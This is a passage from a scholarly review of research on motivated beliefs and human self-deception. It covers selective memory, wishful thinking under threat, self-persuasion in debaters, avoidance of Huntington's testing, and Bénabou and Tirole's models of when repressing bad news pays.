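Experimenters also usually ask for the new belief moments after giving feedback. A person who updates correctly on bad news but forgets it over the following weeks would therefore appear unbiased, even though she is doing what Self 0 does in the memory game.

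Even a strong response to bad news can fit the theory, because a defensive pessimist has a reason to exaggerate it. Since this reasoning could be used to explain away any result, a researcher must establish in advance which belief would be useful to the subject, and include neutral questions to measure ordinary errors. The most damaging finding for Bénabou and Tirole's theory would be that people respond equally to good and bad news about qualities they care about, when they don't expect to learn the truth for a long time, and still remember the bad news months later.

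## Do people forget bad news, and do they allow for it?

In Bénabou and Tirole's first model, Self 0 makes bad news harder to recall, and Self 1 takes into account that bad news may have been forgotten. The model depends on both steps, but experiments on immediate responses to feedback can't observe them. Models in which people choose their beliefs directly need neither step. To test the mechanism, researchers have to find out whether people forget unwelcome facts more often than welcome ones, and whether they then distrust what they remember.

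### Facts that suit one's own side

Bénabou and Tirole credit Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) with the first economic experiment on selective recall. Subjects represented opposing sides in a labour negotiation. They all received the same materials from a real case, but each side later recalled more of the facts that favoured it. The more their recall differed, the longer they tended to take to reach a deal, and these delays were costly.

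The experiment shows that a person's role affects what she remembers, but not that she got rid of any memories. A negotiator preparing her arguments will spend more time on the facts that help her, and people remember best what they have gone over most. Even this effect is uncertain, since Little and Nunnari found no clear sign of it among people preparing to argue for a ballot proposition.

People can forget on purpose. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Benoit and Anderson (2012), whose subjects reduced their later recall of word pairs, either by blocking a memory as it began to surface or by thinking about something else. This supports the assumption that people can influence λ, the probability of recalling bad news, but it doesn't show that they do so to protect their opinions of themselves.

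### Wrong answers remembered as right

Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), in *Motivated False Memory*, looked for selective memory in a large experiment on intelligence. Their subjects in Singapore and Beijing took a 60-question test. Several months later, they saw six questions with the correct answers, four from the test and two new. For each question, subjects said whether they had answered it correctly, answered it wrongly, never seen it, or couldn't remember.

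In Singapore, subjects earned one Singapore dollar for each accurate memory. They lost a dollar if they remembered a wrong answer as right, a right answer as wrong, or an answer to a question they had never seen. Saying "I don't remember" paid nothing.

The table shows the range of results across the four old questions for the 701 Singapore subjects in the 2018 draft by Chew and colleagues.

| What subjects said later | Those who had answered wrongly | Those who had answered correctly |
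|---|---|---|
| Remembered the opposite result | 23–33% | 5–6% |
| Didn't remember, or said they had never seen the question | 41–50% | 27–31% |

For the two new questions, 56 and 63 percent of subjects said they remembered answering correctly, while 4 and 5 percent said they remembered answering wrongly. The results in Beijing had the same pattern.

Bénabou and Tirole give slightly different figures, from a 2013 draft. They report that remembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as remembering a right answer as wrong, and that 56 percent of subjects remembered solving the new questions and 9 percent remembered failing them. In the 2018 draft, the ratio is closer to five and the gap for new questions is wider.

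However, these subjects scored 55.7 out of 60 on average, or 93 percent, so anyone who had forgotten an answer could sensibly guess that it had been right. Suppose people forget 30 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong, and guess "right" five times out of six. They will then report 25 percent of their wrong answers as right and 5 percent of their right answers as wrong, which is close to what Chew and colleagues found. Someone who guesses "right" with a five in six chance of being correct also expects to gain 67 cents, whereas admitting that she doesn't remember would earn her nothing.

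Guessing could also explain the results for the new questions. Among subjects who wrongly thought they had answered one, 92 to 93 percent said they had got it right. Chew and colleagues conclude that false memories are too flattering, because the share of correct answers on the four old questions ranged from only 59 to 87 percent. But a subject who couldn't place a question might have guessed from her performance on the whole test, and she would then have been right to say "correct" 93 percent of the time.

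The higher rate of forgetting after wrong answers is harder to explain by guessing, but it can also be explained without motivated forgetting. Subjects with higher scores said "I don't remember" less often, so those who gave wrong answers probably had worse memories in general. Someone who can solve a puzzle can also work out what she must have answered, which is harder for someone who picked an answer at random.

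Chew and colleagues reply that guessing can't explain why false memories were more common among people with a stronger present bias. They measured this bias by comparing subjects' choices between money tomorrow and money a month later with the same choices set almost a year ahead. Subjects who were unusually impatient about the near future were more likely to remember wrong answers as right and to remember solving questions they hadn't seen before, but no more likely to forget their wrong answers.

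This correlation is the experiment's best evidence for a motive, but it doesn't support Bénabou and Tirole's model as it stands. In that model people can lose memories but can't invent them, and they lose them partly to overcome present bias. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model so that people can also invent good news. If Self 0 invents a success whenever she has received no news, Self 1 will know that a blank memory means bad news, so forgetting bad news gains nothing. People with a severe present bias should therefore rely on false memories, which fits the results. The correlation could still have another cause, such as impatient people answering without much thought.

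### Feedback that fades

Florian Zimmermann (2020) came closer to observing the memory game. He gave people feedback on a test of cognitive ability and varied how long they waited before reporting their beliefs. Good feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of bad feedback faded. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) report in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* that Zimmermann's participants remembered their feedback accurately straight after receiving it, but their memories were biased a month later.

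So the participants took in the bad news but later forgot it, which may be one reason studies of immediate responses to good and bad news disagree.

Ordinary forgetting would have weakened memory of both kinds of feedback. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, show that forgetting has no long-run effect on what a person does if she is equally likely to recall every experience. But if she recalls her good performances more readily than her bad ones, she can go on underestimating a task's difficulty, and doing it too often, however much experience she has.

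Zimmermann also found that the bias shrank when he paid people for accuracy. Bénabou and Tirole's account predicts this, since denial can then lose people money. But Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, points out that such results show only that people can improve their beliefs when paid to. Someone with a poor memory and no wish to deceive herself might also take notes, or search her memory for longer, if money were at stake.

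### Managers who misremember their rank

Outside the laboratory, people often receive the same kind of feedback for years. Huffman and colleagues studied managers at a chain of food and drink stores, who compete for quarterly bonuses. Each manager receives a table ranking all of them and discusses it with a superior. The median bonus is about 22 percent of base salary for the quarter, so managers have good reason to follow the rankings closely.

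In late 2015, 239 managers took part in two tasks:

- **Prediction.** They guessed which fifth of the ranking they would be in at the end of the quarter, and earned about $22 if they were right.
- **Memory.** They recalled their rank in the second quarter, which they had learned about two months earlier, and earned $1.50 if they were within ten places.

Huffman and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate what managers should have predicted, using the earlier quarterly results of the 77 managers with long enough records. Of these, 48 percent predicted a better result than the model did and 21 percent predicted a worse one. On average, they were too optimistic by about half a quintile. Experience didn't help. About 36 percent of managers with less than two years in the job predicted correctly, compared with 35 percent of those with more.

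The managers with the best results remembered them quite accurately. The others made large mistakes, mostly in their own favor. Those who remembered their past results as better than they were were especially likely to be overconfident about the future. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky* describes a similar pattern in three studies of about 900 stock investors, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been and were overconfident about future ones.

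Benoît and Dubra showed that a rational population can look overconfident when people state only the outcome they think most likely. Huffman and colleagues therefore also built a model of Bayesian learning in which managers had private information, and chose the kind of information that best fitted the managers' predictions. That kind was implausible, and the model still didn't match the data. When they added the managers' biased memories instead, they could no longer reject the model.

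### What this implies about self-correction

A biased memory doesn't necessarily make someone overconfident. A manager who knows she tends to forget bad quarters can allow for this, and the naivety parameter χ measures how much she does.

Suppose half of her quarters are good, and she forgets 60 percent of the bad ones or records them as good. She will then remember nothing bad about 80 percent of her quarters. The table shows how sure she will be that one of these quarters was good, and her average confidence across all quarters.

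| Correction (χ) | Belief when nothing bad comes to mind | Average belief that a quarter was good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 71% |
| 0 | 100% | 80% |

Only a manager with a χ of 1 is right on average, so if biased memory causes the real managers' overconfidence, their χ must be below 1. They also don't seem to learn how forgetful they are, even though every new ranking table gives them a chance to compare their memories with the record.

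But the link between memory and overconfidence doesn't show which causes which. Conlon warns that when researchers ask people to estimate something about their past, the answers may reflect what people think of themselves. A manager who has always overrated her ability and has forgotten her rank will guess that it was good, and will also predict a good result next time. Her memory will look biased even though she has forgotten good and bad quarters equally. The small reward for accurate recall would not have stopped her from guessing.

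Huffman and colleagues accept that other mistakes may contribute. For example, managers might underestimate how much each ranking tells them, or be so sure of their ability that they never consider that they might be bad at the job. Either mistake could keep them overconfident even if they forgot nothing.

### A bias from pleasant reminiscing

Conlon's own experiment separates memory from guesswork and gives a direct measure of how far people correct for it. It works as follows:

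1. Participants name nine classes they took at school or college. The survey decides in advance how many of these will be classes they did well in, either four or five, and the rest are classes they did badly in.
2. They discuss three of the classes with a chatbot. A coin toss decides whether these are all successes or all failures, and participants know this.
3. A week later, they estimate the chance that a randomly chosen class from their list was a success. They also write down as many of the nine classes as they can remember.

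The last task matters because participants could not list a class just by having a high opinion of themselves. The 370 participants in the final sample listed 72 percent of the classes they had discussed, but only 46 percent of the others. The conversations also affected their beliefs.

| Topic of the conversations | Successes as a share of the classes recalled | Average belief about the share of successes |
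|---|---|---|
| Successes | 63% | 62% |
| Failures | 42% | 45% |

If participants had fully corrected for the conversations, the two groups' average estimates would have been the same. The gap in beliefs was 79 percent as large as the gap in recall, and Conlon could not rule out that people made no correction. This is strong evidence of naivety because the cause of the bias was easy to see. Participants had spent up to 22 minutes discussing only successes or only failures, and they knew the topic was random. People who gradually forget a criticism over several months have much less to alert them to the bias.

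Conlon also asked participants which classes they would like to discuss, and carried out a few of these choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. Among those who were not warned about the later questions, 45 percent chose successes, 10 percent chose failures, and the rest chose a random mixture. Following everyone's choices would therefore have made them too optimistic, on average, about how many of the nine classes had gone well.

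The participants don't seem to have wanted this belief. The survey itself had fixed the number of successes, so a high number was no reason for pride. Before they chose, Conlon told half the participants that they would later earn money for accurate answers about the classes, and this made no difference to their choices. Only 3 percent of the people he told mentioned any effect on their later memory or beliefs when they explained their choice. Many said they liked thinking about times they had done well, or that they would have more to say about certain classes.

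People can therefore end up with a flattering belief because they enjoy flattering thoughts. This enjoyment is a kind of motive, but not a strategic one. In terms of the memory game, Conlon's participants behave like a Self 0 who has no wish to influence what Self 1 will believe.

Bénabou and Tirole could reply that people need not be aware of such plans, so the reasons people give are weak evidence. The money test is harder to answer, although a possible bonus of $2 may have been too small to change a habit.

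Rehearsal could also explain some of the earlier findings. People who receive good feedback may think about it more often over the next month than people who receive bad feedback. Chew and colleagues rightly object that rehearsal can't create memories of questions that subjects had never seen, but sensible guessing could explain those memories.

One way to tell the two theories apart is to look for overly positive memories that make people pessimistic. Conlon's model predicts that people will exaggerate how good the distant past was the most, because they have had more time to reminisce about it. Suppose three years were equally good, at 50 on some scale, but a woman remembers them, from earliest to latest, as 60, 55 and 50. If she is sure that nothing has changed, she will expect about 55 next year, which is too optimistic. If she thinks there may be a trend, she could conclude that life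 is getting worse and expect 45. Conlon cites surveys in which Americans tend to say that the country was at its best during their own childhood and is at its worst now. Someone who managed her memories for comfort or motivation would seem to have little reason to choose that belief.

### If forgetting stands for other things

Bénabou and Tirole write that selective recall in their theory "should not be taken literally". It also represents inattention and misinterpretation, which enter the equations in the same way. Bénabou accepts that psychologists would see these as very different processes.

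This does make the account harder to refute, because people who respond properly to bad news at first may forget it later, and those who still remember it, as Sharot's subjects remembered the risks they had learned about, may have misread it. Researchers can still test the combined result of these processes. Weeks after bad news, a person who deceives herself should be more hopeful than the evidence she received justifies, whichever process is at work. If people who wanted to believe something were no more hopeful than the evidence justified, that would count against every version of the account.

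The processes also differ in ways that the equations leave out. Showing a manager her old ranking should correct her belief if she has forgotten it, but not if she remembers it and blames bad luck. If she remembers the ranking but has misinterpreted it, forgetting can't explain why she doesn't reconsider it, so the theory needs another reason, such as the self-persuasion that Kunda described.

If recall is taken less literally, the account also becomes more similar to models of chosen belief, which don't specify how people distort their beliefs. The clearest remaining difference is metacognition, or how far people allow for their own forgetting. The evidence from managers and from Conlon's participants suggests that they correct for it only weakly.

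Naivety weakens one of Bénabou and Tirole's main results, the claim that honesty and denial can each become a lasting habit. They say that it only strengthens their main results. In the worked example of their first model, both habits are possible for β between 0.667 and 0.8 if people correct fully for their forgetting. If χ is 0.2, roughly the degree of correction in Conlon's experiment, a person who always hides bad news believes her clear memories enough to put her chance of success at 73 percent instead of 60. Hiding bad news then carries a greater risk of overconfidence, and both habits are possible only for β between 0.667 and 0.706.

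## Do beliefs move with stakes, costs and uses?

Bénabou and Tirole expect motivated beliefs to respond to costs, benefits and stakes, because people hold these beliefs for their benefits. Experimenters can test this by making people hope for one answer, charging them more for a wrong one, or giving them someone to persuade. A mechanical error of reasoning should stay much the same under all three changes.

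### Giving people a side

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*) gave pairs of subjects 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One subject in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They tried to agree on a settlement, knowing that a judge who had read the same material would set the award if they failed. They also privately predicted the judge's award.

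Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the case file, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 percent failed to settle. Both groups bargained over the same money, so the difference seems to come from how the first group read the file.

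Selective attention, rather than wishful thinking, could have distorted that reading. A plaintiff preparing to bargain may concentrate on the arguments she is about to use, then base her prediction on what she remembers best. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) found that the bias disappeared when they asked participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This fits the attention explanation, but listing weaknesses might also make a comforting belief harder to defend.

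The size of the effect is uncertain too. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Settlement was again rarer when participants knew their side early, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. They still count the replication as a success, and found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole link between early knowledge and failure to settle.

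Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec (2010) used a task that involved no arguments. Participants predicted which of two types of pattern would come next, then saw the pattern and identified it, earning money for both answers. Their identifications were biased towards their predictions, and more so when a correct prediction paid more. The effect of pay suggests a motive, because a larger payment gives participants more reason to want their prediction to be right. But confirmation bias would also lead people to see what they had just predicted, and the effect of predictions on identifications appeared even in a control condition that largely removed the reason for wishful thinking.

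### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011) removed both the arguments and the earlier prediction. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price on day 100, which could be from £4,000 to £16,000. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000. In the rest they were "bakers", who had to buy wheat and earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price fell short of £16,000. He halved these rates in two sessions. Everyone could also earn a bonus for an accurate forecast.

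Students playing farmers forecast prices £452 higher than those playing bakers, with a standard error of £123. The gap is less than 4 percent of the possible range, but it is hard to explain without wishful thinking, because both groups had the same charts and wheat prices had no bearing on their self-image. Hedging, which also worried Barron, would only have narrowed the gap. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted misstating their forecasts. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

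The gap was £628 among the more confident half of the students and £276 among the less confident half. This counts against the possibility that students thought forecasting was hopeless and wrote down the price they wanted, because the least confident students should then have shown the largest gap.

The experiment also separates two theories that agree about most of this. Applied to Mayraz's payments, the optimal expectations model implies that

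gap ∝ stake × uncertainty ÷ accuracy bonus

In Mayraz's own model, the gap depends only on the stake and the uncertainty. Both models predict a larger gap on charts that are hard to read, and Mayraz found a gap of £635 on the more uncertain charts and £269 on the others. But only optimal expectations predicts that a larger bonus will shrink the gap.

| Maximum accuracy bonus | Observed gap | Gap if it shrank as optimal expectations predicts |
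|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | £645 | £60 |

The apparent rise could easily be due to chance, but Mayraz could reject the predicted fall. He could not tell whether the size of the stake matters. Halving it roughly halved the gap, to £260, but only 24 students in the analysis had the smaller stake.

These results may not be robust. When Samir Huseynov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with farmers and bakers, they found apparent pessimism instead.

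### The threat of a shock or a loss

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) noticed that field studies of wishful thinking usually concern things people dread, while most laboratory studies use prizes, so they gave their participants something to dread.

In Engelmann and colleagues' first experiment, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the direction designated as dangerous, there was a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds. The participant's answer affected her chance of earning a bonus for accuracy, but not her chance of a shock. The researchers measured wishful thinking as her accuracy on harmless patterns minus her accuracy on dangerous ones. They kept switching the dangerous direction so that a habit of seeing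 left tilts could not produce a difference.

Three further experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Threat | Task | Participants | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge one tilted pattern | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge one tilted pattern | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Loss of £1 | Combine eight tilted patterns | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
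| Loss of £1 | Say whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

Participants' accuracy averaged 78.1 percent on harmless patterns and 69.8 percent on dangerous ones. Individuals differed a good deal, and some consistently leaned towards the answer they feared.

Ambiguity made the bias larger in all four experiments, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would suggest. With the shock, for example, the bias was about 2.4 points on the clearest patterns and 8 points on the hardest. Hu and Papadokonstantaki, in contrast, found that ambiguous feedback removed asymmetric updating. But their participants could see clearly what the feedback was and were unsure only of its reliability, whereas the blurred patterns made the evidence itself hard to see.

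In the dot experiment, threats barely changed average accuracy compared with neutral trials in which nobody could lose money, because people gained about as much accuracy on harmless patterns as they lost on dangerous ones. If fear had simply made people clumsy, average accuracy should have fallen. The bias also doesn't seem to depend on participants believing that their answers controlled the losses, because the 81 percent who later showed that they understood the rules had a bias of 8.3 points, much like everyone else's.

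Half the patterns in the shock experiment were dangerous, so participants who fully corrected for their own wishful thinking should have put the chance of danger at 50 percent on average. They put it at 48.6 percent. The shortfall is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it is evidence against the view that people who deceive themselves are fully Bayesian.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The loss group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the gain group showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction. Hedging may explain the reversal, since among people who said they liked risk, the reversal was small and could be due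 to chance.

This could be why Barron found no bias when his participants stood to win £10. It also fits the emotional model better than it fits a general theory that people believe whatever would make them richer. But the emotional model needs amending, because as Bénabou wrote it, a pound not gained counts the same as a pound lost.

### What higher pay for accuracy does

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model much like those in which people choose their beliefs at a cost. A participant weighs relief from dread against the chance of losing the accuracy prize and the mental effort of believing something her eyes contradict. The model implies that

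wishful thinking = 2 × s × (chance of the shock) × (pain of the shock) ÷ [accuracy prize + 2 × mental cost]

where s is the weight on anticipatory utility, the chance of the shock is the one that follows a dangerous pattern, and the mental cost is higher when the pattern is clear. The formula correctly predicts the effect of ambiguity, but it does less well on money. Raising the prize from £0.10 to £8 in the second experiment left the bias almost unchanged, at 16.6 points with the small prize and 17.0 with the large one. The first and third experiments also showed no significant reduction. Participants had not overlooked the prize, because they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when it was large.

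If the mental cost were very high, the model would imply that the prize hardly matters. At a cost equivalent to £100, for example, the larger prize would reduce wishful thinking by only about 4 percent. But the formula would still imply that the bias grows in proportion to the pain of the loss. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.

This second failure is less damaging than it looks, because a loss fifty times larger may not hurt fifty times as much. Each loss was a fifth of the participant's starting money in both conditions, and average anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale with the larger loss.

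Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. Burgh and Melo assume a similar limit, and in both accounts the size of the stake makes no difference. Higher pay would then reduce bias only by leading people to collect better evidence.

The dot experiment tested this, because participants had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots and could count them. The higher prize did improve accuracy. It also reduced wishful thinking among the 38 percent who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53 percent who never did. The 9 percent who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little bias at either prize. People chose whether to count, so differences between these groups may partly reflect the kinds of people in them. The effect of the prize on the occasional counters is better evidence,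 because each of them faced both prizes.

This explanation could reconcile some earlier findings. Zimmermann's participants had less biased memories when he paid them for accuracy, and they could respond by searching their memories for longer. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions and found them no less optimistic about their own team, but the fans could not have learned who would win by trying harder.

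On this evidence, accuracy payments do not reduce distortion as the cost side of the theory predicts. People don't seem to adjust their beliefs slightly each time the payment changes. The results count most clearly against optimal expectations, and they fit Mayraz's model or a fixed limit on distortion better. They also pose a problem for Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which Self 0 compares the gains from denial with the losses.

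The sums were small, however. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking cost a participant in the second experiment at most about £0.87, or ten minutes' pay on the recruitment website. Someone deciding about surgery has more reason to be careful, and usually more ways to find out the facts. But the homes that securitisation managers bought in 2005 suggest that large stakes don't guarantee accuracy.

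### Believing something in order to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. In the anticipatory utility models, having an audience should not change what someone privately believes. If Trivers was right, people should become more confident when they have someone to convince.

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran two experiments with a total of 688 subjects, who took a demanding cognitive test. Half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, all the subjects reported privately how well they thought they had done. Those who had been told about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

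To find out whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave subjects partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. The more confident subjects were more persuasive in the meetings. Confidence was therefore useful, and people became more confident when they had a use for it.

An experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to Bénabou and Tirole, subjects who knew they would face a competitive task became overconfident only when confidence gave them a strategic advantage.

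Having to persuade others can also shift people's own beliefs about the outside world. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion. Before the debates began, debaters had moved towards their assigned side. They were more likely to accept facts that supported it, more sympathetic to its cause, and more confident that its case was stronger. Paying them more for accurate answers made no detectable difference.

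This could happen without any wish to believe. Suppose a debater starts out 50 percent confident in the motion, and each argument multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. While preparing, she thinks of three arguments for the motion and one against, so her odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. Her opponent does the reverse and ends up at 31 percent. Neither allows for having looked mainly for arguments on one side, a mistake Conlon's participants also made after discussing only their successes. A subject who prepares to tell an interviewer how well she did may likewise think mostly of the questions she found easy.

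The debates partly tested this explanation, since each side then heard the other's best arguments. If the two sides had differed only because they lacked those arguments, hearing them should have narrowed the gap, but on average it did not. However, people may defend a view once they have argued for it in public, so this result doesn't show that the original shift was strategic.

A better test would give everyone the same preparation and vary only whether sincerity helps. Some participants would face an interviewer, while others would have an audience that sees only a written score. The second group would have no use for real confidence, even though they spent just as long thinking about their successes. If they became as overconfident as the first group, rehearsal would be the better explanation.

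### Refusing to find out

Experimenters can assign stakes but not a fatal gene, so evidence on the most serious beliefs comes from observing what people choose to find out.

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) followed people at risk of Huntington's disease. They mostly refused the test, and their average estimate of their own risk stayed near 40 percent however bad their symptoms became. Bénabou adds that at nearly every stage of the disease, about 15 percent of the untested put their risk at zero.

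If 15 percent answer zero and the average is 40 percent, the others must average about 47 percent, which is close to the 50 percent risk that every child of a carrier inherits. Some people may therefore have been repeating a figure they learned years earlier, without knowing how much a change in their movements should add to it. Huntington's disease can also impair patients' awareness of their own symptoms. Neither explanation involves wishful thinking, but neither easily explains why people with a 50 percent inherited risk would put it at zero.

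The low rate of testing is harder to explain away. There is no cure, so a sceptic might say that the result is useless, but those who tested positive went on to change their plans for retirement and money. (People who choose to be tested may be keener planners than the rest, which would exaggerate the contrast.)

Oster and colleagues argue that optimal expectations can explain both the optimism and the refusals. Suppose good health is worth 1 and illness 0, and that someone who falls ill without having prepared for it loses a further C. With anticipation and outcomes weighted equally, the advantage of staying untested and feeling sure of good health is

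½ × risk × (1 − C)

If C is below 1, she values hope more than planning and refuses the test whatever her risk. If C is 1.2 and the nuisance of taking the test is 0.05, she prefers testing to confident ignorance once her risk is above 50 percent. A population with both types would mostly refuse but would test more often as symptoms worsened, as people in the study did. As before, this explanation works only if the process that selects her beliefs also decides whether she takes the test.

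How much people must understand about their own wishful thinking before they will avoid information is the subject of Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*. Imagine a woman who is unsure what her pension is worth and would like it to be worth more. In Bronnikov's model her wish raises her estimate by a × variance, where a is the strength of the wish and the variance measures her uncertainty. A precise statement leaves her less room for hope. If she understands this, she will open it only when its practical benefit is at least

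½ × a² × variance × (share of the variance that the statement removes)

If a is 0.5 and the variance is 4, a statement that removes three-quarters of her uncertainty must be worth at least 0.375 to her, while a vague one that removes a quarter must be worth only 0.125. The equations imply that this threshold rises with precision, although Bronnikov's introduction says it falls. If she doesn't know that she is prone to wishful thinking, she will open any statement that has no net cost.

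In this model, avoiding information is therefore a sign of some self-knowledge. This is in some tension with the evidence that managers and Conlon's participants hardly correct for their selective memories. But a person may dread the news in a particular envelope without any general understanding of how she distorts news.

In *The Ostrich Effect* (2009), Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi used records from Scandinavia and the United States and found that investors checked their accounts more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. The basic version of Bronnikov's model doesn't predict this, because the threshold depends on how uncertain the woman is, not on whether recent news was good. It could predict it if falling markets also made her more uncertain, or in a further version where she is sensitive to the kind of news she receives.

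Eliaz and Spiegler object that fixed feelings cannot make a Bayesian seek information when hopeful and avoid it when worried, and their objection applies here too. Karlsson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that looking changes the feelings themselves. An investor who has read in the newspaper that shares have fallen already knows roughly what she has lost, but seeing the figure in her own account makes the loss hurt more and forces her to get used to it sooner. She may therefore avoid logging in even if her beliefs are accurate.

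Trading could also explain why investors look at their accounts more in rising markets, since they have to open their accounts to trade and may trade more when markets rise. Eil and Rao's laboratory result avoids this problem, because the subjects who would pay not to learn their rank had nothing to trade.

Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, describes a study by Müller of about 4,000 Kenyans. At age 22, they were asked how many children they wanted, and the average answer was 3.3. Ten years later, they remembered it as 3.7 on average, giving roughly 40 percent weight to the original plan and 60 percent to how things had turned out. The interviewers then offered to tell them their original answers, and in some cases to pay them half an hour's typical wage if they asked. Bénabou interprets the responses as a wish not to face unplanned births. The memories alone would not show this,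 because someone who had forgotten her answer might sensibly guess it from the size of her family. Turning down money to hear the real answer is better evidence, provided she had no other reason to want the interview to end.

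## Does self-deception leave a person better off?

Psychologists disagree about whether flattering beliefs are good for people. According to Bénabou and Tirole, supporters such as Albert Bandura and Martin Seligman point to studies in which moderate "positive illusions" help people feel and perform better. Critics such as Roy Baumeister find the evidence unconvincing and worry that standards slip when people hear no criticism.

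Economic models also differ on whether self-deception leaves a person better off. In the memory game, a person who habitually hides bad news from themselves can't fully trust good news either, and the harm from that doubt can outweigh the benefit of hiding the bad news.

### How repression spoils good news

The researcher in Bénabou and Tirole's first model has a β of 0.75. Her chance of publishing is 40 percent if she receives bad news and 80 percent if she doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The effort of revising the paper may be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows her expected payoff in each equilibrium, judged by Self 0's preferences and leaving out the common discount factor.

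| What she does with bad news | Payoff after bad news | Payoff after good news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always records it | 0.0750 | 0.3000 | 0.1875 |
| Records it half the time | 0.0750 | 0.2750 | 0.1750 |
| Never records it | 0.0788 | 0.2588 | 0.1688 |

Full repression gains her less than 0.004 after bad news but loses her about 0.041 after good news. Because she can't trust a clear memory, she gives up once the cost passes 0.45 instead of 0.6, so she skips revisions that are worth doing.

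A person who habitually hides bad news from herself can't restore trust in her good memories by recording the next piece of bad news. She would still distrust them, and she would lose the small benefit of hiding the news. Bénabou and Tirole call this kind of outcome a "self-trap". Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer avoids the trap because she decides whether to learn before she knows what the news will be, and so takes into account the good news she might miss.

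Sometimes a person would be better off being honest with herself but can't sustain it. If the researcher's β were 0.6, honesty would give her 0.168 on average and full repression 0.151, yet full repression would be the only equilibrium. Before any news arrived, she would want to make it harder to deceive herself later. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can help by reminding a person of facts she has reason to forget, and by showing someone stuck in denial that a more honest pattern is possible.

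### When repression pays

Now suppose a man with the same possible abilities has a β of 0.7 and a project that always costs 0.35. He works only if he puts his chance of success above 50 percent.

If he is honest with himself, he works after good news, for a payoff of 0.45, and gives up after bad news. But the project is worth 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 to his earlier self even after bad news. If he always represses bad news, he estimates his chance at 60 percent and works in both cases, which raises his average payoff by 0.025, from 0.225 to 0.25.

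He distrusts good news as much as the researcher does, but this does him no harm because an estimate of 60 percent is still enough to make him work. Repression harms people most when they often face tasks they would take on if they trusted good news but not if they doubted it.

Bénabou and Tirole turn this into a condition on φ(c), the probability density of effort costs. When repression is free, always hiding bad news is better than always recording it if, at every cost,

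−d ln φ(c) / d ln c > (2 − β) / (1 − β)

The left side measures how quickly the likelihood of a cost falls as the cost rises. With β at 0.75, the right side is 5, so for repression to be worthwhile, a cost twice as high must be less than 1/32 as likely. With β at 0.5, it must be less than 1/8 as likely, so repression is more often worthwhile for people with a stronger present bias. If the inequality is reversed at every cost, honesty is better. The researcher's costs were all equally likely, which makes the left side zero, so honesty was better for her.

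Bénabou and Tirole summarise the result by saying that denial can be worthwhile when tasks are very difficult and willpower is weak. But the result depends on how rare the higher costs are, and difficulty alone can make denial worse. If the man's project cost 0.45, an estimate of 60 percent would no longer be enough to make him work. A habit of repression would then lead him to give up a project worth 0.35 whenever the news was good.

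Small changes in circumstances can also reverse the answer. Suppose his β is 0.8 and the project costs 0.35 on most days and 0.62 on the rest. If 80 percent of days have the lower cost, repression gives him 0.200 on average and honesty 0.198. If only 70 percent do, repression gives him 0.175 and honesty about 0.185. Either habit can last in both cases, so he could be stuck with the worse one.

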